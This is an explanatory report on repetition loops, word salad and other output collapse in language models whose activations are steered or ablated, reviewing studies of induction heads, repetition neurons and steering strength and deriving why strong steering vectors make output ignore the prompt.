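# Repetition and output collapse when a language model's internals are perturbed: causes, measurement and reporting

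## What is perturbed, and what broken output looks like

A large language model produces text by passing numbers through many layers of computation. A perturbation is a deliberate change to those numbers while the model runs, or to the model's weights. Researchers perturb models to learn what a part of the model contributes, or to push the output towards a behaviour, such as a more cheerful tone or a greater readiness to refuse. Mild perturbations often have the intended effect, but past some strength the text tends to break down. The model may repeat a word, recycle the same few phrases, or stop almost as soon as it has started.

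*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) includes a good example of output collapse. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, summarise an article about household energy bills. The unperturbed model wrote ordinary news prose (one sentence begins "The government has urged households to reduce their consumption to cut bills"), though it was slightly muddled and attributed high Scottish bills to high spending in Northern Ireland. When the researchers added a vector for toxic language to the model's internal activity at the highest strength, the summary was a single swear word repeated to the end.

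A classifier for toxic language might well score broken text as a success. When Braun and colleagues steered without help from the prompt, toxicity barely changed until the steering was strong enough to ruin the text, so a chart of toxicity alone would be very misleading.

### How the model writes

The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes all the text so far as input, scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. It cannot revise earlier tokens, so a bad token becomes part of the input for every later one.

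Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, measured how much broken text in the context affects what a model writes next. For an art installation, they made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* endlessly, using the last ten passages it had written as context. When there was no intervention on the model, a second language model rated 82% of the next passages clean after ten clean passages and 28% after ten broken ones.

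Inside the model, each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream (3,072 numbers long in that Llama model). Each layer reads the stream twice and adds something to it twice. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the step in this form, where h is the stream as it enters the layer:

a = h + Attention(h)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of heads working in parallel, and its output is the sum of their outputs, so a researcher can alter one head without altering the others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can perturb, such as a head, a neuron, a whole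 layer, a single weight or a direction in the residual stream.

The two equations leave out one operation. Before a block reads the stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. In the version that most current open models use, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain g, entry by entry:

norm(h) = g · h / √(mean of h²)

So the blocks respond to the direction of the residual stream and hardly at all to its length. Doubling the whole stream leaves the next block's normalized input unchanged, but adding one very large vector makes everything else in the stream small by comparison.

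After the last layer the model normalises once more and turns the stream into a score z for each token in the vocabulary. The decoding method decides what to do with the scores. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random, with probabilities that depend on a temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Many experimenters also use a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by a number above 1 and multiplying negative scores by it. Wei and colleagues still collected many loops when sampling at temperature 0.8 with a penalty of 1.2. Because the penalty directly discourages repetition, repetition counts taken with it are not comparable to counts taken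 without it. The decoding method is therefore part of the description of a setting, along with the model, the component, the strength and the prompts.

### The operations

Adding a vector is the commonest perturbation, and most papers call it activation steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the strength, with α = 0 for the unperturbed model. Researchers usually compute v as the average of the stream over texts that show a behaviour minus its average over texts that lack it. Some instead use an SAE feature, which is one of the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many rarely active parts. Where in the text v is added also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) distinguishes steering at every token, including those in the prompt, from steering only at generated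 tokens.

The value of α alone is hard to interpret because the length of v differs from study to study. Braun and colleagues ran multipliers from −5 to 5 on vectors of whatever length the subtraction gave. Wei and colleagues reported the length of the addition as a fraction of the stream's average length at that layer, ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖, and varied it from 0.05 to 0.5. This fraction is much easier to compare between models. In one sweep, Wei and colleagues used vectors meant to steer *away* from broken text, starting each time from a single broken passage. Even these vectors broke the text when the addition was large. The judge rated 83% of the continuations clean with no steering, 78% at a fraction of 0.05, and 10% at 0.5.

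The second operation multiplies what a component writes. If a head or neuron adds the vector o to the stream, scaling replaces it with

o′ = (1 + α)o

so that α = 1 doubles the contribution and α = −1 removes it. Where a paper reports the factor 1 + α itself, the neutral value is 1 and not 0, an easy thing to misread in a chart.

Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and it comes in two common kinds. Zero ablation sets the output to nothing:

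o′ = 0

Mean ablation puts in its place the component's average output ō over some reference set of texts:

o′ = ō

The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter a lot. Suppose a head writes nearly the same vector for every input, and later layers have adapted to that vector during training. Zero ablation removes the vector, whereas mean ablation keeps it and removes only the variation across inputs, so a claim that a component matters is weaker if it rests on zero ablation alone.

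Projecting out removes a direction from the stream rather than a component's output. With u a direction of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

h·u measures how far the stream points along u, and the formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest unchanged. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this directional ablation and list it with vector addition among the most frequently used methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a more general formula, h′ = h + (s − h·u)u, which moves the stream to a chosen value s along u. The paper applies it only when the stream falls short of a threshold. With s set to 0 and no threshold, the formula is the same as projecting out.

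### The forms of failure

A completion is one text that the model generates from one prompt. A degenerate completion is one that fails a stated test of form, which can happen in several quite different ways. Most of the examples in the table come from the *Typhoon* passages of Wei and colleagues. These passages include both steered and unsteered runs, so they illustrate the forms of failure but do not prove what caused them. The best source for answers that end too soon is *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which steered Qwen3.5-27B on harmful requests and found near-empty text when the steering was strong.

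| Form | Example | Origin of the example | Repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word loop | "sailors splash sailors sailor splash sailors sailors sailors", and on in the same way | Wei and colleagues | Yes, verbatim |
| Phrase loop | "Soft breeze blows across the deck of the launch", three times running | Wei and colleagues | Yes, verbatim |
| Phrase recycling | "the personal aspects of the daily lives of the people", returning among near-copies | Braun and colleagues | Yes, with small changes |
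| Word salad | "MacWhirr clingeth tao wreckage loshnin ship" | Wei and colleagues | No |
| Placeholder text in an intact template | A tidy numbered list with "[item]" after every number | Invented | Only of the filler |
| Early stopping | A word or two, or nothing | *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | No |
| Drift off the task | "Chief Mate Jukes trudged through the knee-deep snow", in a story set in the South China Sea | Wei and colleagues | No |

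Looping and recycling are the two categories that authors most often fail to separate. Wei and colleagues classify both as "phrase repetition". Their instructions to the judge include an example passage in which a sailor has massive legs, massive toes and a massive chest. No phrase in it is immediately repeated, so a test for back-to-back repeats would pass the text, although any reader would see that something had gone wrong.

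Both kinds appear in the energy-bills example. When Braun and colleagues pushed the model away from toxic language, it produced a long, sugary paragraph about the positive aspects of people's lives that kept repeating the same few phrases. When they pushed harder, the output was mostly the word "and", with an occasional "warm" or "happy". Loops occur at both ends of the range, so they don't depend on toxic content as such.

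Word salad and early stopping need watching because a repetition count can miss them. An empty answer contains no repeated words, so it gets the best possible score on such a count. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* labels both near-empty text and repeated markers "nonsense"; one of its outputs at α = 3 opens with the same marker four times. This is reasonable for a quick tally of unusable answers, but the tally mixes a failure that a repetition count would find with one that it would miss.

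Placeholder text is awkward in a different way, because its headings or list numbers are in order but there is filler where the content should be. Wei and colleagues use a fixed rule to catch passages that consist only of placeholder text before they reach any judge model.

Drift is the hardest form of broken output to judge, because each sentence can be fine on its own. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models often lost track of the user's prompt and turned entirely to the steered behaviour. The average coherence score, which rates how fluent and sensible a text is, was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. The paper attributes the drop to repetition and non sequiturs, so drift can occur alongside repetition. In the *Typhoon* runs, the model also drifted by abandoning the story and speaking as a chat assistant,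 in one case offering the number of a crisis line.

Steering explains only part of the degenerate output in the *Typhoon* runs. The judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering, but it also flagged 50% with no steering. Drift was common under every method, while incoherent language rose most under ordinary steering and the assistant's voice appeared almost only with steering. The researchers needed the unsteered runs to distinguish the failures linked to steering from those that were common anyway.

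A model that drifts off topic can also recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to steer models away from the question. In only 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still on. The smaller models they tested did this less often. Even rare recoveries are a reason to judge the whole completion rather than just its opening.

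The table does not cover invented facts. Braun and colleagues describe two stages as steering strength increases. The model first makes up facts that suit the steering, such as happy events that the article never mentioned, and only later starts to loop. The invented facts appear in well-formed sentences, so no test of form detects them. A setting that produces no degenerate completions may therefore already be damaging the output.

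### Collapse, and two things that resemble it

The degeneration rate is the share of completions in a setting that are degenerate, and a setting has collapsed when that rate passes a stated threshold. This report uses "collapse" only for settings, but the literature uses the term more loosely. Izawa and colleagues, for example, call individual broken texts "collapsed generations".

The better-known phrase "model collapse" refers to something else, which happens in training. There, researchers train a model on text or images that an earlier model produced, train the next one on the output of that, and watch what the chain loses. A common finding is a loss of variety, with rare kinds of example vanishing first. The damage sits in the weights of the later models. An over-steered model has the same weights as before, and if one sets α back to zero and starts afresh, it writes normally again.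 (Where the perturbation changed a weight, one has to restore the weight.)

Even the training literature uses the term "collapse" inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including shrinking variance, the disappearance of rare data, and error that grows without limit. They describe a dispute over an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round of training on synthetic data and then levelled off. Both groups read the same figure correctly, but one called the result collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Reporting that a steered model "collapsed" without giving a threshold invites the same dispute.

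A third phenomenon is repetition across separate calls to a model, which requires neither training nor perturbation. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, and so on for fifty rounds. Under greedy decoding, the chains usually fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "begin" and "start" in "We begin with a prologue". Sampling delayed the cycle or prevented it within the fifty rounds. Each output is a sound sentence, so the repetition is visible only across calls. This differs from a loop inside a single completion, which an unperturbed model can also produce.

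## How a transformer falls into a loop without any perturbation

Language models fell into loops long before anyone steered them. For *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and used greedy decoding to continue a passage about a lunar crater. After a sentence on the crater's age, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then kept repeating it. Simple imitation can't explain the repetition, because back-to-back repeats of a whole sentence make up only 0.02% of the model's training text.

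### Each repeat makes the next more likely

To study repetition, Xu and colleagues copied a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. This let them compare, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. More copies raised it further, with almost no dips, until it levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect.

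The effect appeared with sentences from books and Wikipedia, and even with strings of random tokens. Probability rose faster for sentences that were fairly likely at the start, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences.

Long loops become much more likely if each repeat raises the probability of the next. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that has just finished a phrase repeats it with probability 0.5, however often the phrase has already occurred. The probability of ten repeats in a row is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the probability instead rises with each repeat from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97, then stays at 0.99 for the last five, the probability of ten in a row is about 0.26, even though the first repeat is no more likely. A model that stays at 0.99 will repeat the phrase another 99 times on average before it stops, compared with once at a constant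 0.5.

The same pattern appears in newer models than the small, old one from 2022. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The probabilities for the next token looked fairly ordinary at the start of a loop, then became more and more lopsided as the text repeated.

Self-reinforcement is a good explanation of why loops last but a weaker one of why they begin, because the researchers in the 2022 experiment supplied the first copies themselves.

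### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known copying mechanism in a transformer, a kind of attention head called an induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. In the small models where researchers first traced this operation, it takes two heads in different layers.

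In the invented text "Rain fell on the harbour. Rain", a head in an earlier layer has already added to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "fell" records that "Rain" came just before. At the second "Rain", the induction head matches the current token against those records, finds "fell", and raises the score of "fell". If the model writes "fell", the head next raises the score of "on", and the copying can continue in this way through the full stop. "Rain" followed the first full stop, so the head then raises the score of "Rain" again, which closes the loop. Something other than this copying had to produce the second "Rain", but copying can supply every token after it.

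The rule doesn't depend on meaning, which fits the finding that repeating even a random string makes further repetition more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that these heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt, so they aren't simply a defect to remove.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They argued that induction heads come to dominate the output scores during repetition and suppress other heads' contributions, and they proposed a way to limit the induction heads' influence. The idea is plausible, but Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, seven months after posting it, so it is not enough to support an argument on its own.

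### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked beyond attention heads, for MLP neurons that become more active once a loop is under way. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with between about 2 and 3 billion parameters. A text counted as looping if the same ten-token sequence occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and the loop began where the second copy began. Each neuron then got a score:

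Δ = (mean activation over the 30 tokens after the loop begins) − (mean activation over the 30 tokens before)

Only a few neurons had a high Δ. Most of them were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four kept rising as the loop went on.

A high Δ shows that a neuron is active during loops, but not that it causes them. To test causation, the researchers generated 100 new looping texts per model and set the top neurons to zero from the point where the repetition had begun. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best choice of settings, and the text stayed grammatical. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. The researchers estimate that the top neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. That estimate comes from the best cases, so it is better read as an upper figure,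 and it leaves most loops unexplained.

Hiraoka and Inui also ran the experiment in the other direction. In 100 texts without loops, they added 1.0 to the activation of the repetition neurons from the 51st token onwards, and many of the texts began to loop. Fewer texts, but still many, looped when they did the same to randomly chosen neurons. They suggest that unstable hidden states are part of the cause. This control may be the paper's most useful result for anyone who perturbs models, because it shows that a loop caused by perturbing a set of neurons is poor evidence that those neurons have anything to do with repetition.

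In one of their examples, about stainless steel sinks, the researchers switched the neurons on and the model finished its sentence without stuttering. It then began to reproduce sentences from before the intervention. This hints that the neurons encourage copying in general rather than favour particular words that are easy to repeat.

There is only weak evidence that induction heads detect repeats and repetition neurons then pass them on. In Gemma-2B, the layer with the most induction heads is the 14th of 18, while the layer with the most repetition neurons is the 18th. In Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the layers where the two are concentrated hardly correspond.

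### Repetition features

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for SAE features that cause repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They strengthened one feature at a time, had the model answer questions, and gave the answers a repeat score from 0 to 1 that rises with the share of words that occur more than once. They called a feature a "repetition feature" if its answers scored 0.4 or more, and a "common feature" otherwise.

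On questions that ask for a list, the headline result from Yao and colleagues is that Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25 with no intervention at layer 29, 0.66 with all of that layer's repetition features strengthened, and 0.27 with an equal number of common features strengthened. The gap between the two groups of features is close to guaranteed, because Yao and colleagues chose the repetition features for raising this score when strengthened, and chose the common features, which served as controls, from those that failed to raise it.

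Turning the features down is a fairer test, because the researchers did not choose them by that outcome. In the same layer, this lowered the repetition score from 0.25 to 0.18 on list questions, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on ordinary factual questions, which had little repetition to remove. Some results are noisy. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example, turning down a tenth of the features raised the score from 0.29 to 0.36.

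There is also some doubt about what the features represent. Those found on more than one set of questions were related to names, times and mathematics. Amplifying a feature for names might cause repetition simply because it makes the model keep writing names. Such a feature might play no part in the loops of an unperturbed model.

### The same loop from different causes

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether repetition is a single problem, as all of the work above assumes, by producing the same loops in two ways. For the natural condition, they gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and kept the cases in which greedy decoding led to a loop. For the prompted condition, they took each looping phrase and wrote it twice in a new prompt, so that the model had a pattern to copy. The output was the same in both conditions, so they could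 compare how the model produced it.

In the natural condition, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the first cycle. In the prompted condition, the probability started low and rose sharply once the context contained two copies. Part of this difference may come from the design. The natural prompts had already led to a loop, whereas a single copy of a phrase without any other context is weak evidence that the phrase will repeat.

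The attention heads provide better evidence. For each head, Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly its output favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, but in natural text they reached full strength only after a couple of repeats. We would expect this pattern if a natural loop starts for some other reason and then activates the copying mechanism.

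Apart from those two, the heads had different effects in natural and prompted loops. In natural loops, most heads contributed a little to the repetition and none worked noticeably against it. In prompted loops, most heads had little effect, but a few worked against the repetition, and their number and strength grew with each cycle. One head in the eighth layer contributed to the repetition in natural loops but worked against it in prompted ones.

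The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a limit p. When the prompt already contained several copies of the repeated text, the prompted loops stayed almost unchanged even at high p. Natural loops were more likely to turn into a loop of different words.

The evidence for at least partly separate mechanisms is fair but limited. The researchers measured what each head favours, but did not remove any heads to see whether the loop stopped. The two conditions looked much alike in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The results for the largest, with 6.9 billion, are less reliable because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

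### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause in the training text instead. Good writing often repeats words. An article about generals keeps using the word "generals", and a model that has seen the word once can predict it better the next time by copying. When the researchers hid earlier occurrences of these subject words from a GPT-2 model, the probability it gave them dropped noticeably. Hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words and stock expressions did not have this effect. Copying therefore improves a model's predictions during training, even though ordinary text contains hardly any loops.

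To test the connection, they sorted five datasets by how repetitive the texts were, split each into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that had already occurred in it. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

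They then trained models on full datasets while randomly hiding repeated word sequences from the attention blocks, at a rate of 60%. On the Wikipedia data, the repeated share of two-word sequences in greedy output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% in human text. Hiding the same number of words at random only reduced it to 38%. Hiding repeated sequences also made the model worse at predicting real text, which is consistent with the idea that the model learns to copy because copying helps it predict.

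Li and colleagues conclude that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. This is largely compatible with Xu and colleagues' account, because the training data can explain how a model comes to copy, while self-reinforcement describes what copying does once the output contains a repeat. Pipis and colleagues showed how repetitive training data can lead to self-reinforcement. They trained small transformers on walks through a graph, where each step either continued towards a goal or jumped back to the start. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only looped, the trained model behaved normally at first, but once it had jumped back a few times, the probability of jumping back again rose towards 1. Without those rare examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

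The two accounts disagree about what to fix. Xu and colleagues trained models to give lower probabilities to artificially repeated sentences, and reported much less repetition. When Li and colleagues evaluated the same method, the repeated share fell only from 47% to 44%. This favours the training-data explanation, although Li and colleagues were testing a rival's method and had an alternative of their own.

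The training data may also be why chat models loop less than the models they come from. Before any fine-tuning, 48% of the two-word sequences in Llama-2-7B's output were repeats. The share dropped to 15% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a standard instruction dataset with little repetition. When they instead used instruction data built from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive, the share rose to 54%, so learning to follow instructions is evidently not enough to stop the loops.

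### How often unperturbed models loop

The rates in the table come from unperturbed models. Mahaut and Franzon counted any cycle of two or more tokens that ran to the end of a 300-token output. Pipis and colleagues required the same 30-token sequence to appear at least 20 times, in answers of up to 30,000 tokens to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. The two sets of rates are therefore not comparable.

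| Model | Task | Looping outputs, greedy or low temperature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Continue a sentence | 99% | Mahaut and Franzon |
| Pythia-1.4B | Continue a sentence | 82% | Mahaut and Franzon |
| Pythia-6.9B | Continue a sentence | 83% | Mahaut and Franzon |
| Qwen-1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | AIME problems | 76% | Pipis and colleagues |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | AIME problems | 37% | Pipis and colleagues |
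| OpenThinker3-1.5B | AIME problems | 30% | Pipis and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | AIME problems | 4% | Pipis and colleagues |

The Pythia models date from 2023 and had no instruction tuning, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. The reasoning models date from 2025. Newer ones may well loop less, but many researchers perturb small open models like these.

How often a model loops depends heavily on the prompt. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the harder AIME problems and 13% of its answers to the easier ones. Ordinary chat models often looped far less than reasoning models from the same family, even though Pipis and colleagues set a lower threshold for them, counting 10 appearances of the same text as a loop. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was one of the exceptions. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping in every reasoning model they tested.

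One comparison in the table is hard to explain by training data alone. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from text that QwQ-32B had written, yet it looped on 30% of its answers while QwQ-32B looped on 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to errors in learning, and they used the graph task to show how such errors can start a loop.

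In the training walks, the correct step had probability 0.7 and the jump back to the start had 0.3. One junction had five paths, and the model could not learn which was correct, so it would spread the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. The jump back is easy to learn and would keep its 0.3, so greedy decoding would pick it every time. The real transformers behaved similarly, reaching the goal in about 5% of cases with greedy decoding, whereas guessing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

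Something similar happened on a real AIME problem about pairing letters into words. OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a two-letter word is formed and finally got stuck on that statement. The researchers then gave QwQ-32B the same text up to the point where the final loop began. It made progress, also with greedy decoding, so the text alone did not force the loop.

A model can also loop by repeating the same mistake. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same error, reached the same contradiction and started over. In the graph task, the researchers reproduced this pattern with a model that had learned the probabilities almost correctly but slightly preferred one or two paths. The preference persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing those paths. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same, even though greedy decoding never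 selected it, so copying from its own output can't be the whole reason for the repetition.

Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't correct the underlying errors. In the version of the graph task with the hard junction and some exploration in the training walks, the model at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the small models after finding a fault in the original training. The fault did not affect the measurements on the existing open models.

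### How a perturbation can tip the balance

A model already has these mechanisms before it is perturbed. A perturbation can start a loop by making one phrase so likely that the model writes it twice, after which copying can continue the loop. A strong steering vector that favours a handful of words could plausibly do this. A perturbation can also weaken whatever would have ended the loop, without changing how likely the first repeat is. The heads that push against prompted loops might be what normally ends them, although Mahaut and Franzon are unsure what role these heads play.

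A perturbation can make loops last much longer by slightly raising the probability that they continue. Suppose that an unperturbed model continues a loop with probability 0.9 per cycle, and that a perturbation raises this to 0.99 (again, the numbers are invented). The chance of ten more cycles rises from 35% to 90%, even though the perturbation starts no new loops. A count of looping texts would rise whether the perturbation started more loops or prolonged existing ones. Distinguishing these effects requires recording how many completions begin to repeat and, separately, how many of those stop repeating, both with the perturbation and at α = 0.

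## Why adding or amplifying a direction breaks the text

The same steering vector can work well at one strength and ruin the text at ten times that strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give what they call the first theoretical analysis of why this happens. They solve a very simple model exactly, derive one result for real transformers, and compare both with the behaviour of eleven language models.

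### A model simple enough to solve

In the simple model, each token belongs to exactly one concept. The paper's toy vocabulary has nine tokens in three concepts (lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters). All the tokens in a text belong to the same concept, so "aab" can occur but "aBβ" can't. The next token can belong to any concept. Each token has a fixed probability after texts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other texts.

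The network only stores a vector h for each text and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each token. It has no attention heads, stacked layers or normalisation. The researchers also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. They admit that real texts mix concepts, and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

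The steering vector v is the usual difference between two averages, taken here over the stored vectors h. Only a multiplication stands between h and the scores, so adding αv to h shifts the score of each token z by α times a fixed number. (There is also a constant that is the same for every token and so has no effect.) Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this number the token's log-odds:

M(z) = average of log p(z) after texts with the concept − average of log p(z) after texts without it

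M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. If p₀(z) is the probability of a token before steering, its probability afterwards is

p_α(z) = p₀(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ_j p₀(j) · exp(αM(j))

In other words, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

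The score of a target token goes up with every increase in α, so one might expect its probability to go up as well. For most tokens this is true only for a while, because they all compete for a total probability of 1. The slope of the curve is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its log-odds are above this average and loses probability once they are below it. The average itself climbs with α, because steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high log-odds. Eventually it overtakes every token except those at the very top.

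Suppose a model is about to describe someone's mood, and the scores of three tokens are 3 for "fine", 1 for "happy" and −1 for "ecstatic". Each unit of α adds 0 to the first score, 1 to the second and 2 to the third.

| α | Scores | p(fine) | p(happy) | p(ecstatic) | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
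| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 3, 7, 11 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at α = 2, where the average log-odds reaches that word's log-odds of 1, and returns to its starting value by α = 4. The probability of "ecstatic", which has the highest log-odds, rises throughout.

The theorem covers any number of tokens. Except for the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, each token's probability has a single peak, and off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens. So there can be a range of strengths where off-target tokens are becoming less likely while several target tokens are still likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this range is the "sweet spot" for steering. The position of a peak also depends on the probabilities before steering, which differ between prompts, so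 a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another.

The total probability of the target concept has no such peak. "Happy" and "ecstatic" together have a probability of 0.13 at α = 0, 0.67 at α = 2 and more than 0.99 at α = 6, where one of the two words has nearly all of it. A second theorem shows that this total always rises with α, along a roughly S-shaped curve. Someone who measures only how often the target concept appears would therefore see steady improvement while the vocabulary shrinks to a single word.

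The paper's discussion of its second theorem describes some of the other concepts as returning to their unsteered level at large strengths, but according to the theorem their probability goes to zero.

### The cost of a small push

A third theorem concerns cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. For small α, steering increases it by approximately

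ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the tokens' log-odds under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over all texts. The formula has no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is zero.

Halving a small α therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. Under the same formula, two vectors can do different amounts of damage at the same α, because the damage increases with how much the score shifts vary among the likely tokens. A vector that shifted every token's score equally would do no damage.

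In the example, the variance is 0.159, so the formula gives an increase of about 0.079α². At α = 0.5 this is 0.020, close to the exact value of 0.024. At α = 2 it is 0.32, compared with an exact value of 0.66, and at α = 6 it is 2.9, compared with 7.0. A quadratic fitted to gentle steering would badly underestimate the damage from strong steering here.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall assumes perfect training. A real model is not exactly at its best point in every direction, so a small step might slightly improve its predictions. "Overall" also means across all the training data, so a model steered towards joy may get worse at predicting text about tax law and still work well for its intended use.

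### What is left at very large strengths

The simple model leaves out normalisation, which makes a great difference when α is large. In a real transformer, suppose we add αv to the residual stream h at some layer. If R(α) is the total of what the later blocks add, LN the final normalisation and W the unembedding matrix, which turns the stream into scores, then

scores = LN(h + αv + R(α)) · Wᵀ

As α increases, the term αv grows without limit, but R(α) stays bounded because every block reads a normalised copy of the stream. The size of that copy stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes, so what the block writes is bounded too. The original stream h doesn't depend on α.

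Since normalisation ignores the length of a vector, we can divide everything inside the brackets by α (for positive α) without changing the scores:

LN(h + αv + R(α)) = LN(v + (h + R(α))/α)

The fraction shrinks to zero as α grows, which leaves

scores → LN(v) · Wᵀ

For large negative α, the same steps give LN(−v) · Wᵀ. The prompt could affect the scores only through h and R(α), and neither remains in the result, so a sufficiently strong vector makes the model produce the same scores whatever the prompt.

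This can happen quickly. If v has length 10 and everything else in the final stream adds up to a vector of length 100 at right angles to v, the cosine similarity between the stream and v (which is 1 when they point the same way) is 0.10 at α = 1, 0.71 at α = 10 and 0.995 at α = 100. The lengths are invented, and in reality R(α) changes as α grows.

In the simple model, the gaps between scores keep growing as the perturbation grows, so the token with the highest log-odds ends up with all the probability. In a real transformer, normalisation caps the scores, so they settle at finite values and several tokens can keep a share of the probability however large the perturbation gets.

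The limit applies directly only to positions where the researcher adds v. If the steering covers only the prompt, each newly generated token has its own unsteered stream, which still reads from the steered positions through attention.

Similar reasoning should hold for amplifying a component, although the paper does not cover that case. Scaling a component's output o by 1 + α is the same as adding αo, so at large α the scores approach LN(o) · Wᵀ. An MLP neuron's output is a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so the prompt can affect this limit only by changing the activation's sign or making it exactly zero. An attention head writes different vectors for different texts, so when one head is greatly amplified, the scores may still depend somewhat on the prompt.

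### From fixed scores to loops and word salad

If the scores are the same at every step, greedy decoding picks the same token each time. The output is that token repeated to the end, much like the energy-bills summary that consisted of a single swear word.

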